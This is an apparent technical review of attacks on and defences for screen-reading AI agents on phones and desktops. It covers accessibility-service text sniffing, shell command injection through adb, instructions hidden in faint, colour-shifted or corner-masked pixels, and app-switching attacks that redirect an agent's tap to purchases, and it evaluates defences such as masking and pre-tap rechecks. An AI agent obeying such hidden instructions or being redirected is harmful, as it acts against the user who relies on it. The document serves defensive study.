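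Under X11, the older display system on Linux, any program connected to the display can generally read keystrokes meant for other programs and inject its own. Wayland, its successor, delivers keystrokes to the window in use and gives ordinary programs no general way to inject them. An agent can instead request access through the remote desktop portal, a system service that asks the user for consent. Once the user agrees, the agent can type into whatever window is active, but the portal does not check that the input reaches the right program.

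User Interface Privilege Isolation in Windows stops a program from sending input to one that runs at a higher privilege level, such as an administrator's tool. Programs at the same level can still send input to one another and install hooks that record keystrokes. The mechanism therefore doesn't protect an agent from malware when both run as the ordinary user.

### Reading the text after it arrives

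Every measure described so far protects the text only until it reaches the text field, where the app has to receive it in readable form. Android then sends the new text to every enabled accessibility service, including any malicious one.

Zhang and colleagues' service captured the target text in 20 of 20 trials against all five agents, including the two that never use broadcasts. It works whether the text arrives by `input`, through ADB Keyboard or over an encrypted connection. However, the user must first enable it by hand, which is a much stricter condition than broadcast interception requires.

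The researchers call this attack "credential sniffing" and write that it exposes even password fields in plain text, but they did not test password fields. Each trial used the same calendar entry task as before and succeeded if the service captured the payee's name. The results show that ordinary text leaks reliably. Password fields need a separate test because apps can mask them.

Their proposed remedy, "memory isolation", does not address the attack they describe. It would have developers control access to shared memory, keep sensitive data out of files that other apps can read, delete temporary files and separate the agent's processes. These are reasonable precautions, but the malicious service does not use shared memory or temporary files. Android delivers the text to it through an official interface, and would still do so if all of these precautions were in place.

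Since Android 14, app developers have been able to mark a view (an element such as a text field) with the attribute `accessibilityDataSensitive`. Android then withholds the view's contents and events from accessibility services, except those that declare themselves to be tools for people with disabilities. An agent that reads screenshots can keep working, because the attribute does not remove the view from them.

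The mark has to come from the developer of the app that receives the text, so an agent's developer can't add it to somebody else's bank or messaging app. The exception also relies on apps being honest when they declare themselves accessibility tools. Google Play has rules about which apps may do this, but an app from elsewhere does not go through Google Play's review and could make the declaration falsely. Android separately restricts which apps can become accessibility services at all, which may be a stronger defence against such an app.

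A legitimate agent that works through the accessibility service also loses access to the marked fields, just as malware does, unless it qualifies as an accessibility tool.

The developer of a host-driven agent could also have the control program query Android over ADB for the accessibility services that are on, then wait for the user to approve the list before typing a password. Zhang and colleagues did not test this check, which would miss a malicious service that the user believes to be a harmless utility. Signing in with a passkey, which answers a cryptographic challenge instead of sending a password, would leave no password to capture, but messages and account numbers would remain exposed.

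### When the host treats text as a command

The text an agent sends can do damage before it leaves the host PC. To type something, AppAgent's control program appends the model's text to `adb shell input text` and passes the whole string to the PC's command shell. Some characters have a special meaning in a shell, such as an ampersand, which can end one command and start another. If the model copies text containing such a character from the phone's screen, the shell may run the text after that character as a command on the PC.

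Authentication cannot prevent command injection, because the command comes from the agent. A message authentication code would authenticate the attacker's text along with everything else the host sent. The fault is in how the control program builds the command, and it can cause errors even without an attacker. If a user wants to send the text "fish&chips", the host could try to run a program called "chips".

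Zhang and colleagues opened the Windows calculator on the host in 20 of 20 trials against each of AppAgent, AppAgentX, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3. These trials are better evidence that an attacker can run programs on the host than their combined attack on AppAgent, in which the text came from a tampered screenshot. The text printed in their paper for that attack uses a semicolon to separate two commands, which works in the phone's shell but not in the standard Windows shell. If they used the same Windows laptop as in the main tests, the second command may have run on the phone, with only its output saved to a file on the PC.

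The remedy is for the control program to pass the command to the operating system as a list, with the program name, `adb`, and each argument as separate items. The operating system then starts `adb` directly. No shell on the host reads the text, so the host treats an ampersand as an ordinary character. In Python, the language of the code Zhang and colleagues reproduce, this means replacing the single string with a list and removing `shell=True`.

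Filtering out dangerous characters is a poor substitute for authentication. The Hacker News found that AppAgent's current code removes spaces and single quotation marks but leaves semicolons, ampersands and redirection symbols. A longer blocklist might catch those, but special characters vary between shells, and people sometimes need to type them.

Open-AutoGLM was the only one of the five to resist the attack. Zhang and colleagues credit its Base64 encoding, whose output contains none of the characters that would split the command, while The Hacker News credits its use of lists. Either should have been enough to protect the host.

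`adb shell` passes its arguments to a second shell on the phone. Passing the command as a list of arguments protects the host, but an unencoded semicolon in the text can still split the command on the phone, and the part after the semicolon would run with the debugging account's privileges. Zhang and colleagues describe host injection as "entirely preventable" by avoiding the host's shell, which is right for the host, but a developer who uses `adb shell input text` also has to quote the text for the phone's shell. Encoding the text in Base64 solves this problem too, though it doesn't keep the text secret.

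The Hacker News points to the same kind of mistake in Microsoft's agent framework Semantic Kernel, where model output could reach a shell. Microsoft published two numbered vulnerabilities and released a corrected version in 2026. None of the five phone agents had published a security policy when The Hacker News checked.

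## Detecting hidden or altered content in the picture

Secure channels deliver the screen to the agent exactly as the phone drew it, including anything an attacker has placed there. A vision-language model receives the colour value of every pixel, including those that differ too little from their neighbours for a person to notice and those that lie outside the visible glass. An attacker can put text in either place, and a user watching the phone has no reason to step in. Software can try to remove the text before the model reads the screenshot, or to detect it and stop the agent.

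### Faint text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether six models could read a sentence drawn over the screen at opacities from 2 to 20 per cent. At 2 per cent, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19, and AutoGLM-Phone, a small nine-billion-parameter model, in 18. At 8 per cent and above, all six models read it in every trial. The test did not go below 2 per cent, so the lowest opacity at which the models can read the sentence is unknown.

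Text of brightness *T*, drawn at opacity α over a background of brightness *B*, changes the brightness of each pixel it covers by α × |*B* − *T*|. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), black text at 2 per cent opacity darkens a white pixel by about 5 levels, from 255 to 250, and at 5 per cent by about 13. On a mid-grey background, black text at 2 per cent darkens each pixel by less than 3 levels.

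Zhang and colleagues treat 5 per cent as the limit of human vision, citing a 1968 study of how well people see striped patterns. They did not test anyone on phone screens. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Agents See Differently*. They showed people screenshots containing text 12 levels away from its background, equivalent to black on white at just under 5 per cent. Nobody reported noticing the text before the researchers said where to look. (The paper gives the number of participants as 195 in some places and 186 in another.) So text this faint is easy to miss, though someone searching for it may be able to see it.

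Zhang and colleagues' opacity trials tested only whether a model could read the text. Li and colleagues also measured how often hidden content changed what agents did. They added misleading text and a decoy button to 13 apps and gave agents 546 tasks. Averaged over five agent frameworks and three models, the agents chose the decoy in 77.4 per cent of cases on prepared screens and 67.2 per cent in running apps. These averages include attacks through accessibility text as well as screenshots, so they do not isolate the effect of faint text, but they show that fixed content written without knowing the user's request can redirect an agent.

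### What contrast enhancement does

Zhang and colleagues suggest enhancing the contrast of each screenshot before the model reads it, which they expect to make faint text either visible or washed out. Washing the text out would protect the model by removing it. Making the text visible would help a person or a detector find the attack, but would not directly protect a model that could already read it at 2 per cent.

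The simplest enhancement is a global stretch, which spreads an image's brightness values over the full range:

*p*′ = 255 × (*p* − min) / (max − min)

Here *p* is a pixel's old value, *p*′ is its new value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the image. If the pixel values in a dull photograph run from 100 to 150, the stretch makes 100 black and 150 white. But if the image already contains a black pixel and a white one, min is 0 and max is 255, and the formula leaves every pixel unchanged. Black text on a white page is enough to cause this, so a global stretch has no effect on most phone screenshots.

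A local stretch divides the screenshot into small tiles and applies the formula to each. In a tile with only white background and faint text, the values 250 and 255 become 0 and 255, and the text turns solid black. Faint text close to ordinary black text may stay faint, because its tile already spans the full range. Smaller tiles reduce this problem, but a local stretch also exaggerates shadows and colour gradients at any tile size. It is therefore better to give the enhanced copy to a detector and the original to the agent's model. The detector can then flag text that is readable only after enhancement.

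Software can remove faint text by rounding brightness values to coarse steps. With steps of 16 and a maximum of 255, both 250 and 255 become 255, so black text at 2 per cent opacity disappears from a white page. On a slightly darker background, the same rounding can make the text more visible. If the background is 248 and the text 243, the background rounds up to 255 and the text down to 240, so a difference of 5 levels becomes 15. An attacker who knows the steps can choose a background that produces this effect.

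Zhang and colleagues describe contrast enhancement as "partial protection" and report no measurements of it.

### Masking corners and cutouts

To find how many pixels a rounded corner of the screen hides, treat its edge as part of a circle with radius *R*, whose centre lies *R* pixels from both the top and the side of the image. A row *y* pixels below the top is *R* − *y* pixels above the centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, the circle extends √(*R*² − (*R* − *y*)²) pixels sideways from its centre at that height. The remaining pixels, between the circle and the side of the image, are hidden:

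*w* = *R* − √(*R*² − (*R* − *y*)²)

On the Google Pixel 4, *R* is 132 pixels. In the row where *y* is 12, the square root is √(132² − 120²) = √3,024, or about 55, which leaves about 77 hidden pixels. (Zhang and colleagues print 78.)

The hidden strip has less room for text than this suggests, because it narrows further down. A line of text 12 pixels tall that starts at that row has only 56 hidden pixels along its lower edge. The researchers' test command had 14 characters, so fitting it all in one corner would leave about 4 pixels per character. An attacker would have to use tiny type or divide the text between corners. Every agent still read the hidden command on screens with corner radii of 80 to 150 pixels.

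The agent's control program can paint over the areas hidden by the screen's rounded corners and camera cutouts before the model receives the screenshot. On Android 12 or later, an app can get the corner radius from the system, and Android also provides a rectangle around each camera cutout. On a Pixel 4, the four hidden corners together make up about 0.6 per cent of the image, so the agent loses almost nothing. The mask should follow the curve, since a full square at each corner would also cover visible pixels. The rectangle around a round camera hole includes some visible pixels too, but they rarely contain anything an agent needs.

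Zhang and colleagues call masking a workaround and say that software alone cannot fix a mismatch built into the hardware. This seems too pessimistic for an agent, because the model cannot read text that the control program has painted over, even if the display still has hidden pixels. The practical difficulty is matching the mask to the hidden areas on every phone, including after the user rotates it. The researchers did not test masking. They describe an attack through the cutout, but the trials they report used corners.

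Li and colleagues placed their decoy button partly behind the front camera cutout. Masking the cutout would remove the button from the screenshot, but an agent might still tap there if faint text elsewhere directed it to. The control program could therefore also refuse any tap inside a masked area, since legitimate apps have little reason to put a button where users can't see it.

### Text hidden in colour

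Software can describe a pixel by its brightness, *Y*, and two colour values, *Cb* and *Cr*, instead of its amounts of red, green and blue. People notice small changes in brightness more easily than small changes in colour. An attacker can therefore hide text by changing only *Cb* or *Cr*.

GPT-4o read hidden text in every trial when either colour value, *Cb* or *Cr*, was shifted by one level out of 255. To succeed every time, Claude Opus 4.5 needed a shift of two levels, and AutoGLM needed 15 in *Cb* or 11 in *Cr*. Hidden icons required larger shifts in *Cb* of 8 levels for GPT-4o, 15 for Claude and 29 for AutoGLM. Zhang and colleagues' appendix describes these icons as QR codes, but the main text describes the WeChat logo, so it is unclear what the models recognised. The researchers say people cannot see the changes but report no test with people.

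Converting the screenshot to greyscale discards *Cb* and *Cr*, and most of the hidden text with them. Some might survive because computers store colours as whole numbers, and rounding can leave a brightness difference of one level. That difference was enough for GPT-4o to read ordinary faint text. Greyscale also makes the agent's work harder, since apps often use colour to show whether a switch is on or which of two buttons cancels an order. A detector could avoid this problem by searching *Y*, *Cb* and *Cr* separately for text while the model still receives the colour image.

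Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use messaging apps to send images with text hidden in small colour shifts, without needing a malicious app on the victim's phone. They did not test this. Messaging services commonly compress pictures as JPEGs, which usually store colour in less detail than brightness, so compression may erase shifts of one or two levels.

### Random noise, safety prompts and a second model

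An attacker can also influence a model without writing any text. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, the attacker uploads an ordinary-looking picture, such as a product photo, to a website. Software has adjusted its pixels by up to 32 levels so that a particular model outputs an action the attacker chose when the picture appears in a screenshot. The researchers tried three defences on simulated copies of two real sites.

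| Defence | Agent's model and site | Attack success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | LLaVA-1.5-13B, RedNote | 60.75% | 60.21% |
| Second model checks each action | OS-Atlas-Base-7B, NetEase Cloud Music | 43.75% | 36.42% |
| Random noise in uploaded images | LLaVA-1.5-13B, RedNote | 60.75% | 11.84% |
| Random noise in uploaded images | OS-Atlas-Base-7B, RedNote | 26.42% | 1.09% |

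The safety prompt told the agent to follow the user and ignore malicious instructions in what it observed. This made almost no difference, perhaps because the picture contains no instruction for the model to recognise. The second model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each proposed action with the user's request. It stopped about a sixth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it added a model call at every step and blocked some harmless actions. The researchers do not give a false-alarm rate.

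Noise of up to 8 levels per pixel worked far better because the attack depends on a precise pattern of pixel values. However, this noise visibly damaged photographs, and it was added to uploaded images by the website, which an agent's developer does not control. The developer could add noise to the agent's own screenshots instead, but the researchers did not test that, and it might make small print harder to read.

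Adding noise would probably do little to hide faint text. Noise spread evenly between −8 and 8 levels has a standard deviation of about 4.6, enough to obscure a 5-level shift in a single pixel. But the strokes of a word cover many pixels, and random noise largely cancels out across them. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the standard deviation to about 0.5 levels, so the 5-level shift stands out clearly. A model that combines information from neighbouring pixels could still read the word.

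### Comparing the picture with accessibility data

Filter designers have to anticipate how an attacker will hide text. A consistency check instead looks for text in the picture that a second description of the screen doesn't account for, regardless of how the attacker drew it.

This requires a second description. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes web agents that receive only a screenshot from those that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements, and it tests detectors that need page text only on the latter. On a phone, the accessibility data can supply the list. A check could work as follows:

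1. The control program captures the screenshot and the accessibility data as close together as possible. If the screen changes between the two captures, they will disagree even without an attack.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, finds each piece of text and records its position. It should process a contrast-enhanced copy as well as the original, or it may miss text that the agent's model can read.
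3. The program pairs each piece of text with an element in the accessibility data that has similar wording and a similar position.
4. It lists everything that appears in only one source.
5. It decides whether to continue, capture the screen again or stop and ask the user.

The third step needs some tolerance. OCR might read "Osaka" as "0saka", with a zero, so the program should accept a close match. Positions differ too, because OCR draws a tight rectangle around the letters while the accessibility data gives the outline of the whole button. If the letters occupy 200 by 40 pixels inside a button of 900 by 120, they cover only 7 per cent of it, so requiring the two rectangles to be about the same size would reject a genuine match. It is better to measure how much of the text's rectangle lies inside the element, which in this example is all of it.

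Suppose an agent is booking a train ticket, and a malicious app has drawn a nearly transparent overlay across the screen. The control program reads the railway app's own accessibility data and gets these results:

| Item | Text found in the image | Railway app's accessibility data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Tokyo to Osaka" | "Tokyo to Osaka" | Match |
| Button | "Book" | "Book", button | Match |
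| Menu icon | None | "Open menu", button | Accessibility data only |
| Hotel advert | "Rooms from ¥9,000" | Picture with no description | Image only |
| Overlay | A sentence at 3 per cent opacity | Nothing | Image only |

Three items appear in just one source, but only the overlay is an attack. The menu icon has a description because a blind user could not otherwise tell what it does. The words in the advert are part of a picture, and the advert's supplier did not describe them. If the program stopped for every mismatch, it would stop on this screen even without the overlay, and probably on most screens with photographs, maps or videos.

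The program could be more selective, accepting unmatched text inside an element that the app identifies as a picture and stopping only for text that belongs to no element. This would catch the overlay if its sentence ran across the blank space between the heading and the button, but an attacker could then move the sentence over the advert. The program could also treat faint text as suspicious even inside pictures, but visible text in a deceptive advert would still pass.

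The program also needs to record which app owns each window. An overlay can supply its own accessibility data, so if the program pooled the data from every window, the hidden sentence would appear in both the screenshot and the accessibility data and count as a match. Keeping each window's data separate would show that the sentence came from an app not involved in booking the ticket.

Some harmless windows will still trigger false alarms. On the Linux desktop in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, genuine notification banners appear in the screenshot but not in the system's list of windows. A check that compares the two would need exceptions for such cases, and an attacker may try to imitate whatever the exceptions allow.

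### Two inputs without a comparison

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues list "multi-modal consistency validation" among the protections that agents need. They do not explain how it would work, and they did not test it.

All three attacks on displayed content succeeded against MobA, even though it receives both a screenshot and a layout description. MobA gives both to the model to help it choose an action, but the program never checks whether they agree. The model may treat text that appears only in the screenshot as extra information.

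Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At least four of the nine agents that failed against their transparent overlays analysed both the image and the structure of the screen.

A comparison would also have caught only some of the attacks on MobA. It should flag the faint text and the corner text if OCR can read them, because the app in use would not list them in its accessibility data. The fake login page is harder to catch because it fills the screen as a window of its own, so its picture and its accessibility data can match completely. The program would have to detect that the window belongs to the wrong app.

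Text that an app draws in its own window is even harder to detect. In *Effective and Stealthy One-Shot Jailbreaks on Deployed Mobile Vision–Language Agents*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2025) built apps that display a misleading banner only when they detect taps sent through ADB. The banner uses standard interface components and needs no overlay permission. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the attack altered the agent's plan in 82.5 per cent of cases and led to the harmful action in 75 per cent. Standard text components normally appear in the accessibility data, so the screenshot and the accessibility data would probably match. A user who checked the app by hand would not see the banner.

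The check also depends on accurate accessibility data, which a malicious app can falsify for its own window.

### Cross-checks on web pages

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-check for agents that use a browser. One model plans the whole task without seeing the screen, and a second reads the screen and supplies details such as a button's coordinates. Hidden text cannot add new steps to the plan, but it can mislead the second model about which planned step to take or where to click.

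Two added checks test the second model's answer. The first compares it with the browser's Document Object Model (DOM), a structured description of the page similar to an accessibility tree. If the answer includes a button where the DOM has none, it is suspect. The second uses a different vision-language model to check whether the answer fits both the screenshot and the instruction.

Foerster and colleagues also designed an attack against each check. A fake cookie notice inside an advert passes the DOM comparison because the notice is part of the page and appears in both the DOM and the screenshot. Against the second check, they altered an advert's pixels so that the first model gives a plausible explanation and coordinates that fit the instruction, which the verifying model may then accept. They conclude that any defence of this kind can only make an attack less likely to succeed, because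 a click has no fixed meaning that a strict rule could check.

A verifier from a different model family than the agent's should be harder to deceive with pixels adjusted to fool the agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues made pictures to deceive one model and tried them on others. The attack transferred between related models in 14 to 19 per cent of cases in the examples they highlight, but never to or from LLaVA, which has a different design. Such a verifier would offer less protection against faint text, which all six models in Zhang and colleagues' test could read.

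### Checking the target of each click

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks both what the agent is about to click and the reason it gives for clicking. Before each click, the program cuts out the part of the screenshot around the target and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It separately compares the agent's written reasoning with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. The basic version blocks the click if the picture is a closer match to the restricted buttons or the reasoning is a closer match to the dangerous actions. The program doesn't use accessibility data.

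The largest test used 260 screenshots from professional desktop software. For each screenshot, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. The best version blocked 87.4 per cent of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8 per cent of the correct ones. It took about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor, far less time than the agent's own model takes.

Blocking 11.2 per cent of correct clicks is a serious drawback. If errors were independent, a task with 11 correct clicks would have about a 73 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The alarms would also be less reliable in use than in the test, because the test contained a higher proportion of wrong clicks. If 10 clicks in 1,000 were wrong, the program would block about 9 of them along with about 111 correct ones, so roughly one alarm in 14 would be for a wrong click.

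The two comparisons cover different cases. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the picture comparison caught none of the dangerous clicks because the buttons looked the same whether the action was safe or not. The reasoning comparison classified all 20 correctly. But the researchers wrote these scenarios so that the agent's reasoning revealed the danger, for example by stating that it was sending stolen keys. An agent misled by hidden text may give an innocent reason for a harmful click, which would leave the program with little evidence of the danger.

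Liu and colleagues also tested the program on 13 desktop scenarios recreated from an existing safety benchmark. It blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. The researchers acknowledge that the agent clicked something other than its intended target in only one of the seven harmful cases. The program blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

The stored examples also have to be chosen carefully. With one comparison method, doubling the number of text examples cut the safe actions allowed from three of six to one of six. Examples from a different benchmark made the program block every safe instruction. This could be a bigger obstacle for a phone agent, which may have to work in any app the user installs, than for an office system with a few known programs.

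Liu and colleagues also demonstrate an attack in which compromised agent software swaps the pictures of two buttons before the model receives the screenshot. Their program can catch the resulting click only if it gets its own unaltered screenshot. With the altered one, it would find a harmless button at the target and let the click through.

### Detecting suspicious text from the screenshot alone

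*SnapGuard* (2026) is designed for web agents that work only from screenshots. It enhances the image, extracts the text and looks for signs of an injected instruction. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.76. If those two shares were equal, it would have missed about a quarter of attacks, and about a quarter of its alarms would have been false.

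*SnapGuard* reached that score with Qwen3-VL or GPT-4o reading the text, which took about 16 seconds per image. Two versions with ordinary OCR scored slightly lower and took 1.7 and 1.8 seconds. These faster versions need not slow an agent much, because the detector can run while the agent's model chooses an action. Qian and colleagues measured at least 4.18 seconds between screenshot and action on their Android agents, which would be enough time for the detector to finish if it processed phone screenshots as quickly as web pages.

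No one appears to have published measurements of a check that compares an Android agent's screenshots with its accessibility data. The web and desktop detectors suggest that such a check could be fast, but they give little indication of how often ordinary phone apps would trigger false alarms. To find out, researchers would need to run the check on a large set of unaltered screens from many apps, as well as on screens with hidden text.

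## Checking the screen again just before each action

A screenshot with no hidden text can still be out of date by the time the agent taps. If a new window has appeared where the agent is about to tap, the agent sends the tap it has already chosen, whereas a person who notices the window can pull back.

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) traced a clickjacking attack to the gap between checking the screen and acting on it. Clickjacking means getting someone to click something they didn't mean to. Researchers have since built defences that recheck the screen immediately before each action and cancel the action if too much has changed.

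### Several seconds between screenshot and tap

For *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Wenpeng Xu timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in an Ubuntu virtual machine on ten tasks from OSWorld, a set of test tasks for desktop agents. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. With only ten tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is wide, from about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. An attacker who waits one second after the screenshot would have about 5.5 seconds left on average, which Xu wrongly describes as guaranteed. The shortest gap would leave about 2.2 seconds, which is still ample because a new window takes tens of milliseconds to draw.

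*Zero-Permission Manipulation* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *Mind the Gap*) found a similar range of gaps on Android, from 4.18 seconds for AutoGLM to 15.43 for Mobile-Agent-v3, each averaged over ten trials of one task. For some agents, the gap varied little between tasks; mobiagent, for example, averaged 5.50, 5.58 and 5.58 seconds on three tasks. Practice runs on another phone are therefore a good guide to an agent's timing. Adding a small random delay would not help much, because the attacker only has to change the screen at some point within a gap several seconds long.

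Asking a model to look at the screen again is not a good solution either. Xu estimates that this would add about 5 seconds to every step, and the screen could change during that time too, so a useful recheck has to be much faster than the model.

### A correct decision in the wrong app

Qian and colleagues call their app-switching attack action rebinding. In their example, a user asks the agent to write a note. The agent opens a malicious notes app, takes a screenshot and decides to tap the button for a new note. While the model is working, the notes app opens a shopping app, which Android allows without a special permission. The shopping app's "Purchase" button is in the same spot as the new-note button, so the agent's tap buys the item.

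Neither a filter for hidden text nor a model trained to resist false instructions would help, because the screenshot contained nothing false.

Qian and colleagues tested six agents on 15 tasks. They report that redirecting a single tap always worked, and that one tap was enough to send a text message or install an app. Longer attacks required the agent to return to the malicious app after each redirected tap. Agents often did this on their own, because they recognised that they were in the wrong app and tried again. Of the five agents in this test, three returned every time and two returned in 45.7 per cent of cases. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun completed the attacker's action in all 15 tasks, while AppAgent, the most resistant, completed it in ten.

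Confirmation dialogs gave some protection, because the agent takes a new screenshot before answering one. Agents confirmed the deletion of files in only 1 of 60 trials when the dialog appeared without any preparation, but in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first displayed a message about clearing cached files.

The researchers did not test any check that runs before the tap. None of the 67 malware engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged their app, which is unsurprising because opening another app is normal behaviour. They also found that restricting an agent to a set list of apps helped the attacker, because it made the agent return to the malicious app more directly.

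### Checking which app is in front

Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, comparing the foreground activity (roughly one screen of an Android app) before and after each action. If the activity is not the expected one, the agent would take a new screenshot and reconsider.

To prevent action rebinding, the control program would have to check with Android which app is in the foreground when it takes the screenshot and again just before it sends the tap. A check after the tap can reveal that something went wrong, but it cannot undo a payment. In the notes example, the program would find the notes app in the foreground at the screenshot and the shopping app just before the tap, so it would discard the tap. Every single-tap attack in Qian and colleagues' study depends on the foreground app changing between the screenshot and the tap, so the second check should catch them all unless the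 app switches in the short interval between that check and the tap.

If the agent goes back and tries again after finding that the screen has changed, as Zhang and colleagues' proposal allows, it gives the malicious app another chance to attack. It would be safer to stop after a second unexplained change and tell the user which app caused it.

The comparison misses several kinds of change. Qian and colleagues sometimes placed a notification over an app's back button during the gap, so that the agent tapped the notification instead. A notification does not change which app is in front until someone taps it. Wu and colleagues placed transparent overlays over buttons such as "Send" just before the agent tapped, and an overlay need not change the foreground app either. The comparison also misses changes within one app, such as a new price or a list that moves down by one row.

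Zhang and colleagues suggest the comparison as a defence against fake login screens, but finding the same app in the foreground at both checks would not be enough there. Their fake screen appeared within 50 milliseconds of WeChat opening, probably before the agent's next screenshot. The malicious app would then be in the foreground both times. The program needs to compare the foreground app with the one the task calls for, in this case WeChat.

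A check just before each action has to allow for legitimate changes to the screen. Apps routinely open a browser, a camera or a payment screen after a tap. Far fewer change the foreground app while the agent is working out its next action, so comparing the screen only over that interval should raise fewer false alarms. Comparing apps instead of individual activities would also avoid an alarm when an app's opening logo gives way to its main screen. Nobody appears to have measured how often such a check would raise false alarms.

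### Comparing two screenshots on a desktop

Xu built and tested a broader check for Linux desktops. The attacker in this study can run programs in the user's desktop session, but cannot modify the agent or its connection to the model. Before each click, the check works as follows:

1. It takes a new screenshot.
2. It cuts out a patch of 160 by 160 pixels around the target from both the old and new screenshots and measures how similar the two patches are in greyscale. If the similarity is below 0.92, it cancels the click.
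3. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels have changed noticeably.
4. It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window's title contains one of five terms, including "security", "alert" and "warning".
5. If nothing has triggered a cancellation, it sends the click.

The second step uses the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small areas of an image, the standard formula is

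SSIM = ((2*m*₁*m*₂ + *a*)(2*s*₁₂ + *b*)) / ((*m*₁² + *m*₂² + *a*)(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *b*))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average brightnesses of the two areas, *s*₁² and *s*₂² are their variances, and *s*₁₂ is their covariance, which measures whether light and dark pixels fall in the same places. The constants *a* and *b* prevent division by very small numbers. Identical areas score 1. Software usually calculates the score around each pixel and averages the results over the patch.

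Xu tested the check against three kinds of attack. One opened a new window one second after the screenshot, in the form of a corner banner, a warning dialog or a window covering the whole screen. Another kept a window hidden at the position of a "Place Order" button and raised it during the gap. The last used a transparent layer inside a web page. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the results were:

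| Attack | Clicks redirected without the check | Trials stopped by the check | Comparison that stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Warning dialog | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Full-screen window | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Patch in 30, rest of the screen in 15 |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Patch |
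| Transparent layer in a web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 | Rest of the screen, by chance |

In the first four rows, which make up the paper's main result, the check stopped all 180 attack trials. It added less than 0.1 seconds per action, about half of which was spent taking the new screenshot.

### How strong the evidence is

Half of the 180 trials used a banner or dialog that had redirected no clicks in the undefended tests. The dialog still stopped the agent from completing its task, but the banner sat in a corner, away from the target, and the agent clicked the right button. Cancelling the click in the 45 banner trials is closer to a false alarm than to a successful defence, and the defence would also cancel the click if a genuine notification of the same size appeared.

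The other 90 trials are better evidence, since without the check, 75 of 90 equivalent clicks went to the attacker's window. They still cover few situations. The raised-window trials were 15 repeats of three tasks, all on the same checkout page with different text on the attacker's window. The attacker always acted one second after the screenshot and never waited for the check to finish.

The similarity threshold has less room for error than Xu suggests. Xu claims a margin of at least 0.28, based on a similarity of 0.632 in the full-screen attack. But similarity in the raised-window attack ranged from 0.41 to 0.89 across models and tasks. The highest value is 0.03 below the threshold of 0.92, and the lowest value without an attack was 0.97.

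The high similarity values may come from clicks that would have missed the attacker's window anyway. The window ended 295 pixels from the top of the screen, but GPT-4o sometimes clicked as far down as 350. For a click there, the window covers only about 12 per cent of the patch, so the similarity would be close to 0.89. The attacker had positioned the window for Claude, so without the check the attack worked in 57.8 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and never with Qwen3.6-plus. The check nevertheless cancelled every click in this attack for all three models.

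A small change under the click could be harder to catch. The patch contains 25,600 pixels. If the similarity fell to 0 in the changed part and stayed at 1 elsewhere, the average would fall to 0.92 only after about 2,050 pixels had changed, or a 45-pixel square. Some checkboxes and icons are smaller than that. Xu writes that any structural difference at the target would trigger the patch comparison, but by this calculation a small one might not. The comparison of the rest of the screen ignores the patch, and a new window with a harmless title would pass the window-list check. The experiments did not include a window this small.

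The window list did not decide any of the 180 trials. It also could not detect the raised window, which was already on the list when the agent took its first screenshot. The published coordinates put about 7,200 pixels of the attacker's window outside the patch, or 0.35 per cent of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. The comparison of the rest of the screen should therefore have caught the raised window too, although Xu argues that the patch comparison was essential there because nothing changed outside the patch. This would make the check somewhat more robust than the paper claims.

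### False alarms

Xu ran 30 trials without an attacker, and the check did not cancel any actions. Thirty trials are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate per check is *p*, the chance of 30 checks without an alarm is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent, so the trials cannot rule out rates below that at the 95 per cent confidence level.

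If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were 9.5 per cent, the highest rate compatible with the trials, the check would interrupt about 86 per cent of 20-step tasks. The real rate may be lower. To show with the same confidence that the check interrupts fewer than 10 per cent of such tasks, a researcher would need about 570 checks without an alarm.

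The attack trials provide some further evidence about accidental alarms. The transparent layer did not change the picture, so any alarm during those trials was accidental. Each of the three models had one such alarm in 45 trials, which Xu attributes to browser animation. Adding the 30 trials without an attacker gives 3 accidental alarms in 165 trials, or 1.8 per cent. At that rate, the check would interrupt about 31 per cent of 20-step tasks.

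The 0.2 per cent limit, about 4,150 pixels on a full-HD screen, also leaves little room for ordinary changes, because the check compares screenshots several seconds apart. Xu's idle desktop changed by less than 0.05 per cent per second, and these were probably the same pixels each time, such as those of a clock or blinking cursor. A progress bar or a page that is still loading changes new pixels, so the changes add up. At 0.05 per cent per second, they would reach about 0.33 per cent over an average gap, which exceeds the limit.

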